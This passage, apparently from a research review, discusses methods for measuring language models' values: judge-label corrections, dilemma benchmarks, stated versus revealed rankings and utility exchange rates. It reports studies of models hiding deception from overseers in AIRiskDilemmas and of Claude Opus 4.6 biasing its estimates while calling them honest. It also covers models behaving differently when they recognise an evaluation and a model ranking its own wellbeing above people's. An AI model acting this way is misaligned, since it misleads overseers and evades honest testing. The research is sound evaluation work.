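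The correction in the table comes from a random subsample that people also label. If the judge codes N texts and people code n of them, the corrected share is

share = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ + (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

where f is the judge's label and y the human label, each 1 if the value is present and 0 if not. The first sum covers all the texts and the second only the subsample. Suppose N is 10,000 and n is 500 for each model. In a typical subsample of B's texts, people find benevolence in 100, while the judge reports it in 165, of which 85 are correct. The correction is (100 − 165)/500, or −13 points. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference.

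Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to each text, so that researchers can use the corrected labels in later analyses, for instance to test whether benevolence depends on the topic. The corrected label is

ỹᵢ = fᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − fᵢ)

where R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability, fixed in advance, of choosing that text for human labelling. In the example π is 500/10,000, or 0.05. A text that the judge wrongly labelled 1 and a person labelled 0 gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19. The number is meaningless for a single text, but it cancels the false 1s of the 19 similar texts that, on average, nobody checked.

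These corrections remove the bias but don't necessarily add much precision. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, cite both methods and caution that the improvements tend to be small. In the invented example, the corrected share for model B has a standard error of about 1.9 points, while the 500 human labels alone would give 1.8. Giving the judge's labels about half as much weight lowers the standard error to 1.5, roughly what 700 human labels would give. With that weighting, the judge's labels on the other 9,500 texts add about as much precision as 200 more human labels.

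The subsample also has to cover each model separately. If the researchers pooled all 1,000 human labels, they would subtract the average correction of 9 points from both models. The shares would be 16% and 24%, and the false gap would remain. *IssueBench* and *Values in the Wild* report overall accuracy for their coders, which can't rule out such a gap. The problem could also affect Anthropic's comparison of languages, which found that Claude leans most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Part of the described warmth is polite language. If Claude as a coder is more likely to label ordinary politeness as warmth in Hindi than in other languages, some of the difference could come from the coding. Human labels in each language would show how much.

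Social scientists who use LLM coders on human texts often check them less thoroughly. Desai and colleagues searched eight leading journals for papers published between 2022 and September 2025, and found 27 that used a language model for measurement, in 50 tasks. Eight tasks had no reported validation. In 39, the researchers compared the model's output with some reference, but the reference was sometimes another program not validated for the task. Some human-labeled samples were tiny, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. Human labels are also preferable for measuring values because Contreras found that LLM judges agreed with models' self-reports more than human raters did.

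### Whose values does the text express?

A model can express a value it doesn't hold, and even a perfect coder records only what is in the text. For example, a model can write a speech about loyalty because a user asked for one. GPV can measure whether the speech supports loyalty, but not whether the model would favour loyalty without the request. *IssueBench* partly addresses this problem with its neutral framing.

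In real conversations, it is harder to separate a model's values from the subject under discussion. Huang and colleagues found that Claude often mirrors a user's positive values, for example by appealing to authenticity when the user does. Claude may do this because it prioritizes those values or simply because the user raised the subject. The 2026 analysis adjusts for the user's values, but it relies on Claude to identify them. A cleaner test would give every model the same set of requests, though it would be less realistic.

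Neutral essays are hard to read values from because they contain little to code. The models in *IssueBench* usually wrote neutrally on 55 to 76 of the 212 issues. A stance label can't show whether this neutrality reflects a value such as fairness or only a learned habit of giving the safe reply.

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, use role-play to try to get past neutral answers. They wrote 20 four-stage scenarios on subjects such as a union drive and a higher minimum wage. The model first reacts to a conflict, then weighs competing loyalties, then states what is non-negotiable as a deadline approaches, and finally explains what it sacrificed. In one scenario, police install AI cameras and crime falls, but the system wrongly flags the model's character as a suspect. After the role-play, the model reflects on its choices. Three LLM judges score each reply from 0 to 20 on ten traits,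 such as egalitarianism and deference to authority. They also rate how firmly the model commits to a position, from 0 to 5.

Average commitment across eight models rose from 3.08 for direct political questions to 4.47 in the role-play, so the method gives researchers more to code. But Khetan and Khetan accept that they can't fully separate the model's tendencies from those of the character it plays. The scenarios also require a commitment, so the higher score partly reflects that the models followed instructions. Rewording the scenarios had more effect in the later stages, which suggests that the extra material is less stable.

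### The codebook limits what coders can find

The judges in *PoliticsBench* agreed well, with kappas of about 0.84 to 0.91. They all apply the same codebook, so their agreement doesn't show that the codebook is sound. Khetan and Khetan subtract 10 from each trait score, multiply the result by a weight that is positive for traits they class as left-wing and negative for those they class as right-wing, and add up the products to get a total between −100 (right) and 100 (left). They class "nuanced pragmatism", meaning a tendency to balance competing values, as left-wing, with a weight of +0.875, and "moral certainty" as right-wing, with a weight of −1.

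A carefully balanced text will therefore tend to score as left-wing. Suppose it gets 18 on pragmatism, 2 on certainty and a neutral 10 on the other eight traits. Its total is 8 × 0.875 + (−8) × (−1) = 15. Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a balanced text as a check, and it scored 15.5 on average. They attribute this to the judges' idea of neutrality, but the weights alone could produce almost the same score.

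The weights also affect how the models compare. Calculated from the published trait averages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is 27.6 and that of Grok 4.1, the only model to the right of centre, is −17.8. Pragmatism and certainty account for about a third of that gap, although they describe a model's style of argument more than its values. Khetan and Khetan give Grok's overall score as −7.8 and −22.7 elsewhere in the paper, so its exact position is unclear.

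Letting the coding model invent its own labels, as in *Values in the Wild*, avoids a fixed list but gives the model more control over what each label means. A brief instruction also gives it more control. In 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues reviewed, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. One prompt, for example, asked whether a post was "offensive" without explaining the term. Desai and colleagues recommend that researchers write a precise definition and label some texts themselves, even if the definition never goes into the prompt. They cite earlier work in which adding detailed definitions sometimes made the model's labels less accurate, so researchers also need to test the wording of the coding prompt.

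## What do choices in dilemmas show about a model's priorities?

In a dilemma, a model must choose between two actions that serve different values, whereas in an essay it can balance both sides and leave researchers little to record. The researchers label each action with the value it serves before any model sees the dilemma. If a model keeps telling the truth when a lie would protect someone, the researchers infer that it puts truthfulness above protection.

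Economists call a priority inferred in this way a revealed preference. They look at what people buy or do when each option requires giving something up, because answers to direct questions, known as stated preferences, often reflect ideals or what sounds respectable. A written dilemma is weaker evidence than a commuter paying for a faster train, because a model that answers "Action 1" loses nothing and its choice affects nobody. Economists usually class such hypothetical choices as stated preferences. Research on language models uses "revealed preference" more loosely, for any choice in a concrete scenario, so a preference described this way may not show what the model would do with real tools and real consequences.

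### From everyday dilemmas to AI dilemmas

For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 80 on each of 17 topics. In one, a friend has worked hard to cook a dish you dislike, and you can either eat it to show care for the friend or decline it to be honest. GPT-4 also named the values behind each action, 301 in all. A value's score rises when a model picks an action that the value supports and falls when the model rejects one. The six models tested, all now outdated, differed on some basic values. GPT-4 Turbo favoured truthfulness by 9.4%, while Mixtral, an open model, neglected it by 9.7%.

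Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, applied the method to situations an advanced AI system might face. They call their collection of dilemmas AIRiskDilemmas and their procedure for ranking a model's values LitmusValues.

The 16 values are condensed from principles in documents where Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave. They are privacy, truthfulness, respect, justice, equal treatment, freedom, protection, care, wisdom, professionalism, cooperation, communication, sustainability, learning, creativity and adaptability.

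The dilemmas are based on 1,040 short questions from the machine-written sets by Perez and colleagues, such as whether the model would lie about another AI's intentions to keep that AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten three-sentence dilemmas with different settings, and the team drew 3,000 of these at random. In one, an AI has developed treatments for incurable diseases but has manipulated its test results. Shutting it down would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. The model must decide whether to hide the deception in its oversight report.

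Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that support each action and sorted them into the 16 classes. Two people checked the values for 150 dilemmas by rating how strongly each value supports its action. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5, and the raters agreed fairly well (weighted kappa 0.61).

The tested model must reply with only "Action 1" or "Action 2". Action 1 always means doing what the dilemma asks about, and Action 2 means not doing it. A general reluctance to act would therefore count as support for the values Claude tends to list under Action 2. Swapping the labels in half the dilemmas would show how much the ranking depends on the order of the labels, but it would not separate a preference for inaction from a preference for those values.

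### How the choices become ratings

LitmusValues treats each choice as a contest, in which the values behind the chosen action beat the values behind the rejected one. It scores the contests with Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. Before each contest, the ratings give value A an expected score against value B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the contest, A's rating changes to

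R_A(new) = R_A + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K sets how far one result can move a rating.

Suppose truthfulness has a rating of 1,000 and protection has 1,100, and the model reports the manipulated results although patients will lose their treatment. The expected score for truthfulness is 0.36. If K is 32, truthfulness gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or 20.5 points, and protection loses the same number, so they end on 1,020.5 and 1,079.5. If the model had hidden the deception, protection would have gained only 11.5 points, because its rating was already higher.

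The final ratings contain more information than the ranking. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, privacy came first with 1,168 and creativity last with 853. On the usual scale, that gap means privacy should win about 86% of contests between them. Professionalism, protection and wisdom ranked seventh to ninth, with 1,015, 1,009 and 1,003. Professionalism should beat wisdom only 52% of the time, so the order of these three means very little.

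### Values that always appear together

Most actions serve several values at once, and a choice can't show which of them mattered. Suppose care and protection support the same action in every dilemma. They win or lose every comparison together, so their ratings stay equal if they start equal and the researcher updates them together. A model moved only by care would make the same choices, and receive the same ratings, as a model moved only by protection. If an action's appeal is the sum of its values' weights, a weight of 3 for care and 0 for protection gives the same total as the reverse. The researcher can separate the two values only by adding dilemmas in which they support opposite actions or in which only one of them is at stake.

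Real collections of dilemmas contain milder versions of this problem. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) cites a DailyDilemmas case in which Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure is labeled with honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and silence with self, independence and privacy. In one of the AIRiskDilemmas, playing down the risks of another AI supports care and protection, while reporting them supports protection, professionalism and truthfulness. Because both choices support protection, neither shows whether the model values it.

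*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) used a language model to name the single dominant value behind each option in real-world dilemmas. This makes the scoring cleaner, but the other values remain in the text and can still influence the choice between options.

Researchers can also separate bundled values when they write the dilemmas. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* takes 12 pairs of values that are opposites in Schwartz's theory, such as power and universalism, and builds each conflict around one pair. No conflict sets universalism against benevolence, because the theory places them side by side. But each is set against power separately, so a model can favor one over power more often than it favors the other over power.

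None of this shows that the labeled values cause the choices. Raters in Chiu and colleagues' check confirmed that the listed values support the actions, but this doesn't reveal any values that Claude failed to list. Han and colleagues had already found that plausible value labels on short texts rarely predicted which people would agree with the texts.

Researchers can avoid labels by changing one detail of a request and comparing the answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause if it is below. Another version of the prompt reverses the rule. An unbiased model should give similar estimates in both versions, so a consistent difference suggests that the model favours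 the good cause. In one run where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure down in steps to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. This test doesn't present the model with an open moral choice, although the moral stakes of the bet are obvious. It also needs a separate design for each value, so it can't easily rank 16 values.

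### Stated and revealed rankings in LitmusValues

Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. They presented every pair in both orders and with five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. The rank correlation between the resulting ranking and the one from the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding a definition of each value barely changed the correlations, which became −0.118 and −0.279. The clearest mismatch was privacy, which both models ranked 14th when asked directly and first in their dilemma choices.

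The results suggest that these models' stated rankings were of almost no use for predicting their choices. The negative correlations are too weak to show that the models do the opposite of what they say. With only 16 values, a rank correlation has to be about 0.50 or more in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The revealed rankings were more consistent than the stated ones. On Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.762 for revealed preferences and 0.550 for stated ones. GPT-4o scored 0.692 and 0.629. But the team measured revealed consistency across five settings, such as healthcare and education, and stated consistency across five wordings of a bare question. Questionnaire results did not hold up when the instruction changed, and we don't know whether the revealed rankings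 would if the dilemmas stayed the same.

The team ran the dilemmas on more than 20 models. Every developer's flagship ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning came near the bottom. This similarity may reflect how Claude wrote the dilemmas as well as how companies train their models. The flagships differed more on care, which was in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but only 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, an AI grading a student's writing only on technique notices a coded cry for help about the student's home. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to alert a human overseer, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. Giving models more time to reason barely changed their rankings.

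### Do the rankings warn of risky behaviour?

Chiu and colleagues hoped that a model's values could give early warning of dangerous conduct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked which actions in the dilemmas involve any of seven risks, including deception, power-seeking and resistance to correction. For each value, the team calculated the relative risk:

RR = P(risky action | the value supports the chosen action) / P(risky action | it does not)

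The team found that choices in favour of truthfulness had a relative risk of 0.22 for power-seeking. This would be the figure if, for example, 4% of those choices involved power-seeking, compared with 18% of the model's other choices. For choices in favour of creativity, the relative risk of power-seeking was 2.89. For choices in favour of care, the relative risk of deception was 1.69, perhaps because a lie can spare someone pain.

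These figures reflect how the actions were labelled at least as much as how the models behave. Claude labelled the same short descriptions of actions for both values and risks. It will label hiding evidence from an overseer as deceptive, and is unlikely to label it as truthful, whichever model picks that action.

HarmBench, a separate test, gives better evidence. It measures whether models resist requests for help with harms such as cybercrime and bioweapons, none of which appear in the dilemmas. Across 28 models, those with higher ratings for privacy (a correlation of 0.51), truthfulness (0.43) and respect (0.40) tended to behave more safely on HarmBench. Those with higher ratings for sustainability (−0.55), learning (−0.49) and care (−0.48) tended to behave less safely. Six of the 16 correlations were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

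The 28 models are not independent, though, because many come from the same few companies. A company that trains its models to refuse harmful requests may also train them to guard personal data. Individual models can also be far from the trend. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo have the same privacy rating, 1,118, but scored 95.2 and 63.3 on HarmBench. To show that the ratings work as a warning, researchers would have to use them to predict the safety of models that were not used to find the correlations, and do so more accurately than they could from knowing only who made each model.

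### When a general principle meets a particular case

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' stated principles with their choices on subjects such as risk, fairness and dating. They wrote 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and paired them with concrete scenarios that varied one detail at a time. For example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people.

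They measured the gap in two ways. If p is the share of general answers that favour a principle and q is the share of concrete choices that follow it, the absolute deviation is the distance between p and q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The two models shifted by similar amounts, with an average absolute deviation of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average divergence was larger for GPT-4.1, at 0.697 against 0.424, and Gu and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper changes in its internal reasoning. But both measures are calculated only from the two shares. A fall from 90% to 50% and a fall from 70% to 30% both give an absolute deviation of 0.40, with divergences of 0.51 and 0.34 respectively. GPT-4.1's higher divergence could simply mean that its general answers were closer to unanimous.

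Some of the pairs also don't test the same principle. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter or Kate and has to say whom it likes. A model could describe other people accurately and still choose differently when playing a character. Comparing the Peter and Kate versions of the scenario is more informative. As Peter, GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking partner, and as Kate it chose the one with the higher income. In its explanation it mentioned compatibility but never gender, although gender was the important difference between the prompts.

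Claude 3.7 Sonnet is missing from the comparison because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, even though the prompts demanded a choice. It did choose in the concrete scenarios, but Gu and colleagues could measure a gap between principles and choices only for models that stated a principle.

### What happens when "it depends" is an allowed answer

A person asked whether privacy matters more than care might reasonably say that it depends, but LitmusValues does not allow this answer in either part of the test. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 24 models and added two options, one for equal preference and one for "it depends". They excluded these neutral answers from the rankings and reported how common they were.

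When models were free to abstain on the abstract questions, most of them declined to rank most pairs of values. Neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of replies, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, the Llama models still usually picked an action, while versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model gave neutral answers almost every time.

The team compared stated and revealed rankings under three sets of rules. For the 16 models with a published capability score, they also checked whether the two rankings agreed more closely in more capable models.

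| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings | Correlation of agreement with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

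Only the 0.58 is statistically significant.

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 suggests that forced choice created much of the apparent gap for that model. A model with no general view on whether wisdom outranks cooperation must still answer a forced question, and its answer may depend on the wording or the order of the options. Hundreds of such answers distort the stated ranking. When the model can abstain, the ranking is based on the pairs where it has a definite view, and those views match its choices in the dilemmas much better.

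Part of the rise may have other causes. Mahajan and colleagues' new questions include an explicit statement that the two values conflict, which the five original wordings lack. Abstention also changes which values are compared. If a model chooses a side in only a few easy pairs, such as privacy against creativity, its stated ranking will mostly reflect those pairs.

The fall in the last row is different, because too little data remains. A model that gives neutral answers to 98% of the dilemmas leaves only 60 decisive choices for ranking 16 values. We would expect rankings that noisy to show a correlation near zero whether or not the model's words match its choices, so the result isn't evidence for or against a real gap between them.

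A claim that models say one thing and choose another therefore needs to specify the answer options. Chiu and colleagues' negative correlations hold for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet under forced choice throughout. They don't establish that either model holds different values in the abstract and in practice, because some of the abstract preferences may never have existed. Allowing abstention doesn't remove the gap, though, since even a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation in the revealed ranking unexplained.

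Betley and colleagues found a closer connection between stated preferences and choices in a different setting. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, then, in separate conversations, asked them to pick at random between two activities for a user. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they liked more.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking and telling it to always choose the action supported by the higher value. Agreement should have risen sharply. Instead it often fell, and it fell consistently for Claude models. Either the models did not follow the instruction, or they saw different values in the actions from those Claude 3.5 Sonnet had listed in the labels. The second explanation would also be a problem for the labels.

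### Letting models answer conflicts freely

Dilemmas put values in conflict so that a model can't endorse all of them, and most of these designs again use forced choice so that it can't avoid resolving the conflict. Some researchers keep the conflict but let the model write its own reply.

ConflictScope, a system developed by Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2025), generates conflicts between values that the researcher chooses. As Mahajan and colleagues report, models moved from protective values, such as avoiding harm, towards personal ones, such as the user's autonomy, when they no longer had to pick one of two options. A model might choose the cautious option in a test but give the user most of what they want in an ordinary reply. Instructing models to follow a particular ranking improved their agreement with it by about 23% for a set of three values but only about 4% for a set of six. This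 is consistent with the same approach failing for 16 values.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used free replies on a much larger scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations. For each pair, two Claude models and OpenAI's o3 wrote a request that sets the two values against each other, plus two versions in which the user already leans toward one of the values. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising their board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. After removing failed attempts, the team had more than 410,000 requests.

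Twelve models answered the requests freely. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible replies, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and then matched each model's reply to a point on that scale. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever of the two values divides the models more. If six models score 5 and six score 2, disagreement is 1.5, the threshold for counting it as high. Of about 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 divided most of the models.

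Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. A human questionnaire would be unlikely to reveal this, because all the models would presumably endorse all three values. However, Claude 4 Opus also named the values that set each model apart, so the comparison could depend on what it counts as "ethical responsibility".

The study also shows why a choice may not express a settled priority. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 judged whether replies from five OpenAI models, including o3 itself, complied with it. All five failed or were ambiguous on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of requests on which the models strongly disagreed. In many such cases, the rules conflict. For example, one requires the model to assume good intentions, while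 another restricts information that could do harm. The judges also had trouble with the rules, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.42). When the instructions don't settle a conflict, training may not settle it either, and a small change in the request could reverse the model's choice.

### Do models choose differently when they recognise a test?

The purpose of a dilemma is fairly obvious. The instruction for AIRiskDilemmas begins, "You will be given a moral dilemma with two possible actions." A model might recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and give the approved answer but act differently elsewhere. The same problem can arise with questionnaire items whose aim is obvious.

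Telling models about a test can change what they do. In *HarvestBench* (2026), models play a harvesting game in which they can pay to avoid running over animals. Claude Sonnet killed 19% of the animals under the normal briefing and 10% when told that this was an evaluation. When the two models in the experiment were told that their treatment of animals would affect the score, both killed fewer than 1%. If models are told what a test measures, their results can reflect how well they pursue a score.

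It is less clear how much models change when they work out for themselves that they are being tested, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds the evidence mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added remarks about being tested to the written reasoning of eight open models, or removed them, and checked whether the answers changed on four sets of questions, one of which was moral dilemmas. The effects were mostly negligible or small, which suggests that these models had often settled on an answer before they mentioned the test. The largest average shift came on political questions, where a remark at the start of the reasoning moved answers about 11 percentage points towards non-commitment.

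Other researchers found larger effects. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) report that awareness of being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions. These studies measured refusals and concealment, where the approved behaviour is obvious. Models have more difficulty guessing which answer the tester wants in a dilemma between care and privacy, so awareness may matter less there. This argument would not apply to the many AIRiskDilemmas in which one action involves deceiving an overseer.

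A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), found that models can behave more safely after learning about evaluations in training, without ever mentioning an evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in one formal assessment, an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

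Adding realistic detail to a dilemma may not keep a model from recognizing it as a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which looks for signs of this recognition in models' internal activity, reports that awareness depends on whether the task is plausible, not on how realistic the scenario is. A detailed hospital setting won't help much if the model is told to answer "Action 1" or "Action 2", which no hospital would ask it to do. Researchers could place the same conflict in an ordinary task, such as drafting the oversight report, and check whether the model ranks its values in the same order.

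## What do repeated pairwise trade-offs measure?

If a model rates honesty, safety and freedom all at 5 out of 5, the researcher doesn't learn which of them it would give up for another. Dilemmas force a choice, but each action serves several values and comes with a story that can sway the answer. In a pairwise trade-off, the model picks between two briefly described outcomes with no story, such as receiving $3,000 and receiving a car. The researcher uses thousands of these choices to calculate a number for each outcome, called a fitted utility, so that the differences between utilities predict the model's choices. Fitted utilities are supposed to show how strongly a model favours one outcome over another.

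### From choices to utilities

The usual formula goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published it in 1927. It assumes that the appeal of an outcome varies a little each time the question comes up. Outcome x has an average utility μₓ and varies around it in a bell curve with variance σₓ². The respondent picks whichever outcome appeals more at that moment, so

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

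where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose a model picks x over y in 84% of trials and both variances are 1. About 84% of a standard bell curve lies below 1, so the fraction in the formula equals 1, and the gap between the two utilities is √2, or about 1.41. If the model also picks y over a third outcome, z, 84% of the time, then x's utility is 2.83 above z's, and the formula predicts that the model will pick x over z about 98% of the time. If a researcher tests this and the model picks x over z only 60% of the time, these utilities are wrong.

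The predictions depend only on the differences between utilities. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the predictions unchanged, so a utility of zero doesn't indicate indifference to an outcome.

### How Utility Engineering works

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) applied this formula to 18 open and 5 commercial models. Its 500 outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt presents two outcomes as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer. The model must reply "A" or "B", and it answers each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

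Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the procedure looks for the informative ones. It starts with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fits provisional utilities. It then finds untested pairs whose provisional utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, asks the model about those pairs, refits the utilities and repeats. Comparing a kayak with an asteroid strike would add little, because the answer is already predictable. By default, the procedure tests 2N log₂(N) pairs for N outcomes, according to the version Mazeika and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. For 500 outcomes, that is about 9,000 pairs, or 7% of the total.

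To test the fit, the team held back some pairs and checked whether the utilities predicted the model's more frequent choice. The utilities predicted it for 92.0% of the held-out pairs with GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for an artificial respondent that answered at random. The team also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random preferences would put a quarter of all triples in a cycle, but the rate was below 1% for the largest models.

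Held-out accuracy rose with the models' MMLU scores (correlation 0.76). Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible results. A simple probe that predicts an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity did little better than chance in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model but nearly matched the full method in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models acquire value systems as they grow.

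Newer models have overtaken all 23, but utilities fit later models well too. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a replication on seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, with separate utilities for religions, animals, countries and policies. Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4%, and the lowest of the 28 results was 88.9%. Because each utility covered only one kind of item, the good fit doesn't depend on mixing small gifts with catastrophes, although whether such utilities act as incentives is a separate question.

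### A model that always picks the first option

Suppose a model answers "A" whatever the options are. In ten trials of each order, it always picks whichever of x and y is listed first. Pooling the two orders gives x a choice rate of 50%, so the fitted utilities of x and y are equal and the model looks indifferent. If the researchers had always listed x first, they would have recorded a preference for x in every trial.

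Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model picks the same letter in both orders, it is often indifferent between the options. For example, GPT-4o picks "A" in both orders when it has to choose between $3,000 and a car. It picks the money in both orders when the sum is $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000. GPT-4o therefore seems to answer "A" when the options are nearly tied and it can't abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same with "B". Pooling the answers from both orders also improved held-out accuracy for a wide range of models.

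The car example is good evidence for GPT-4o because the habit disappears when one option is clearly better. But the pooled figure alone could be the same for a model that ignores the options. A weak model that answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a kayak and an asteroid strike would also score 50% on that pair. Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting each order separately and checking whether a large improvement to one option overrides the habit.

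Pooling also shrinks small preferences. With variances of 1, a utility gap of 0.5 in favour of x should make a model pick x 64% of the time. If the model also adds a bonus of 2 to whichever option comes first, it picks x 96% of the time when x is first and 14% when x is second. The overall rate is 55%, which the formula converts into a gap of 0.19, still in favour of x but less than half the true size.

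### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates, meaning how many units of one good are worth one unit of another. They included outcomes with different quantities N of each good X, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

for each good. Here b is the utility of one unit, and the slope a is how quickly utility grows with the quantity. Two amounts are worth the same when their curves are at the same height.

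GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and one atheist's life roughly ten Christian lives. They also implied that the model's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly, and they take the exchange rates as evidence of deep biases that ordinary questions miss.

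The rate of ten comes from the fitted curves and depends heavily on the slope. If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e^(gap/a), where the gap is the difference between their values of b. The invented cases below use variances of 1.

| Slope a | Utility gap for one life | How often the model picks the favoured life, one against one | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
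| 0.5 | 1.15 | 79% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 56% | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 56% | 10 |

In the last two rows, the model has the same slight preference between one life and another. The exchange rate rises from 1.6 to 10 only because the model's choices depend less on how many people are saved. A model that barely distinguishes 10 lives from 100 would therefore seem to have extreme biases between countries.

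The team left out goods whose curves fitted badly, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a nearly flat curve can fit very well. Researchers who publish exchange rates should also publish the slopes and the raw choice rates, so that readers can tell which row of the table applies.

### Criticism and replications

In an online reply to critics, Mazeika wrote that the exchange rates were nearly identical across repeated runs. The same prompts therefore give nearly the same rates each time, but the rates could still change with different prompts.

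Khan and colleagues object that the results depend on the answer options. GPT-4o ranked countries when it had to take a side but chose the neutral midpoint for every pair when it could. They averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so their study doesn't provide an alternative exchange rate. It also doesn't make the forced choices meaningless. If GPT-4o were completely indifferent, its choices should average 50% once the orders are pooled, so a consistent lean needs some explanation. But the model may use that lean only to break ties when it can't decline, in which case the lean is weak evidence that it would sacrifice ten people for one.

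The wording of the question is also ambiguous. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model judges an outcome against what it already believes about the world. For example, a model that believes cancer has been cured may see little value in learning that it has. Similarly, learning that someone in a poor country survived a terminal illness might suggest that medical care there has improved, which would help many others. A model that prefers this outcome doesn't necessarily place a higher value on that person's life.

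The team tested several superficial changes on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options and put long software-engineering logs before the question. The resulting utilities correlated strongly across these versions. However, a correlation across many varied outcomes can stay high even if outcomes with similar utilities swap ranks.

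*LLMs Contain Multitudes: How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* (2026) tests a larger change, in the task the model is doing, such as writing a Reddit post or a news article. It compares utilities across tasks, using five models and more than 1.2 million choices. For 50 outcomes in six domains, the broad order between categories stayed the same, but rankings within a domain varied substantially. Exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. The task mattered far more than paraphrasing the prompt or changing how randomly the model samples its replies.

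Exchange rates are less stable than broad rankings partly because of the formula used to calculate them. With a slope of 0.1, changing the utility gap by 0.09 multiplies the exchange rate by about 2.5. The evidence therefore supports claims about which broad kinds of outcome a model favours much better than claims about how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to one life in another.

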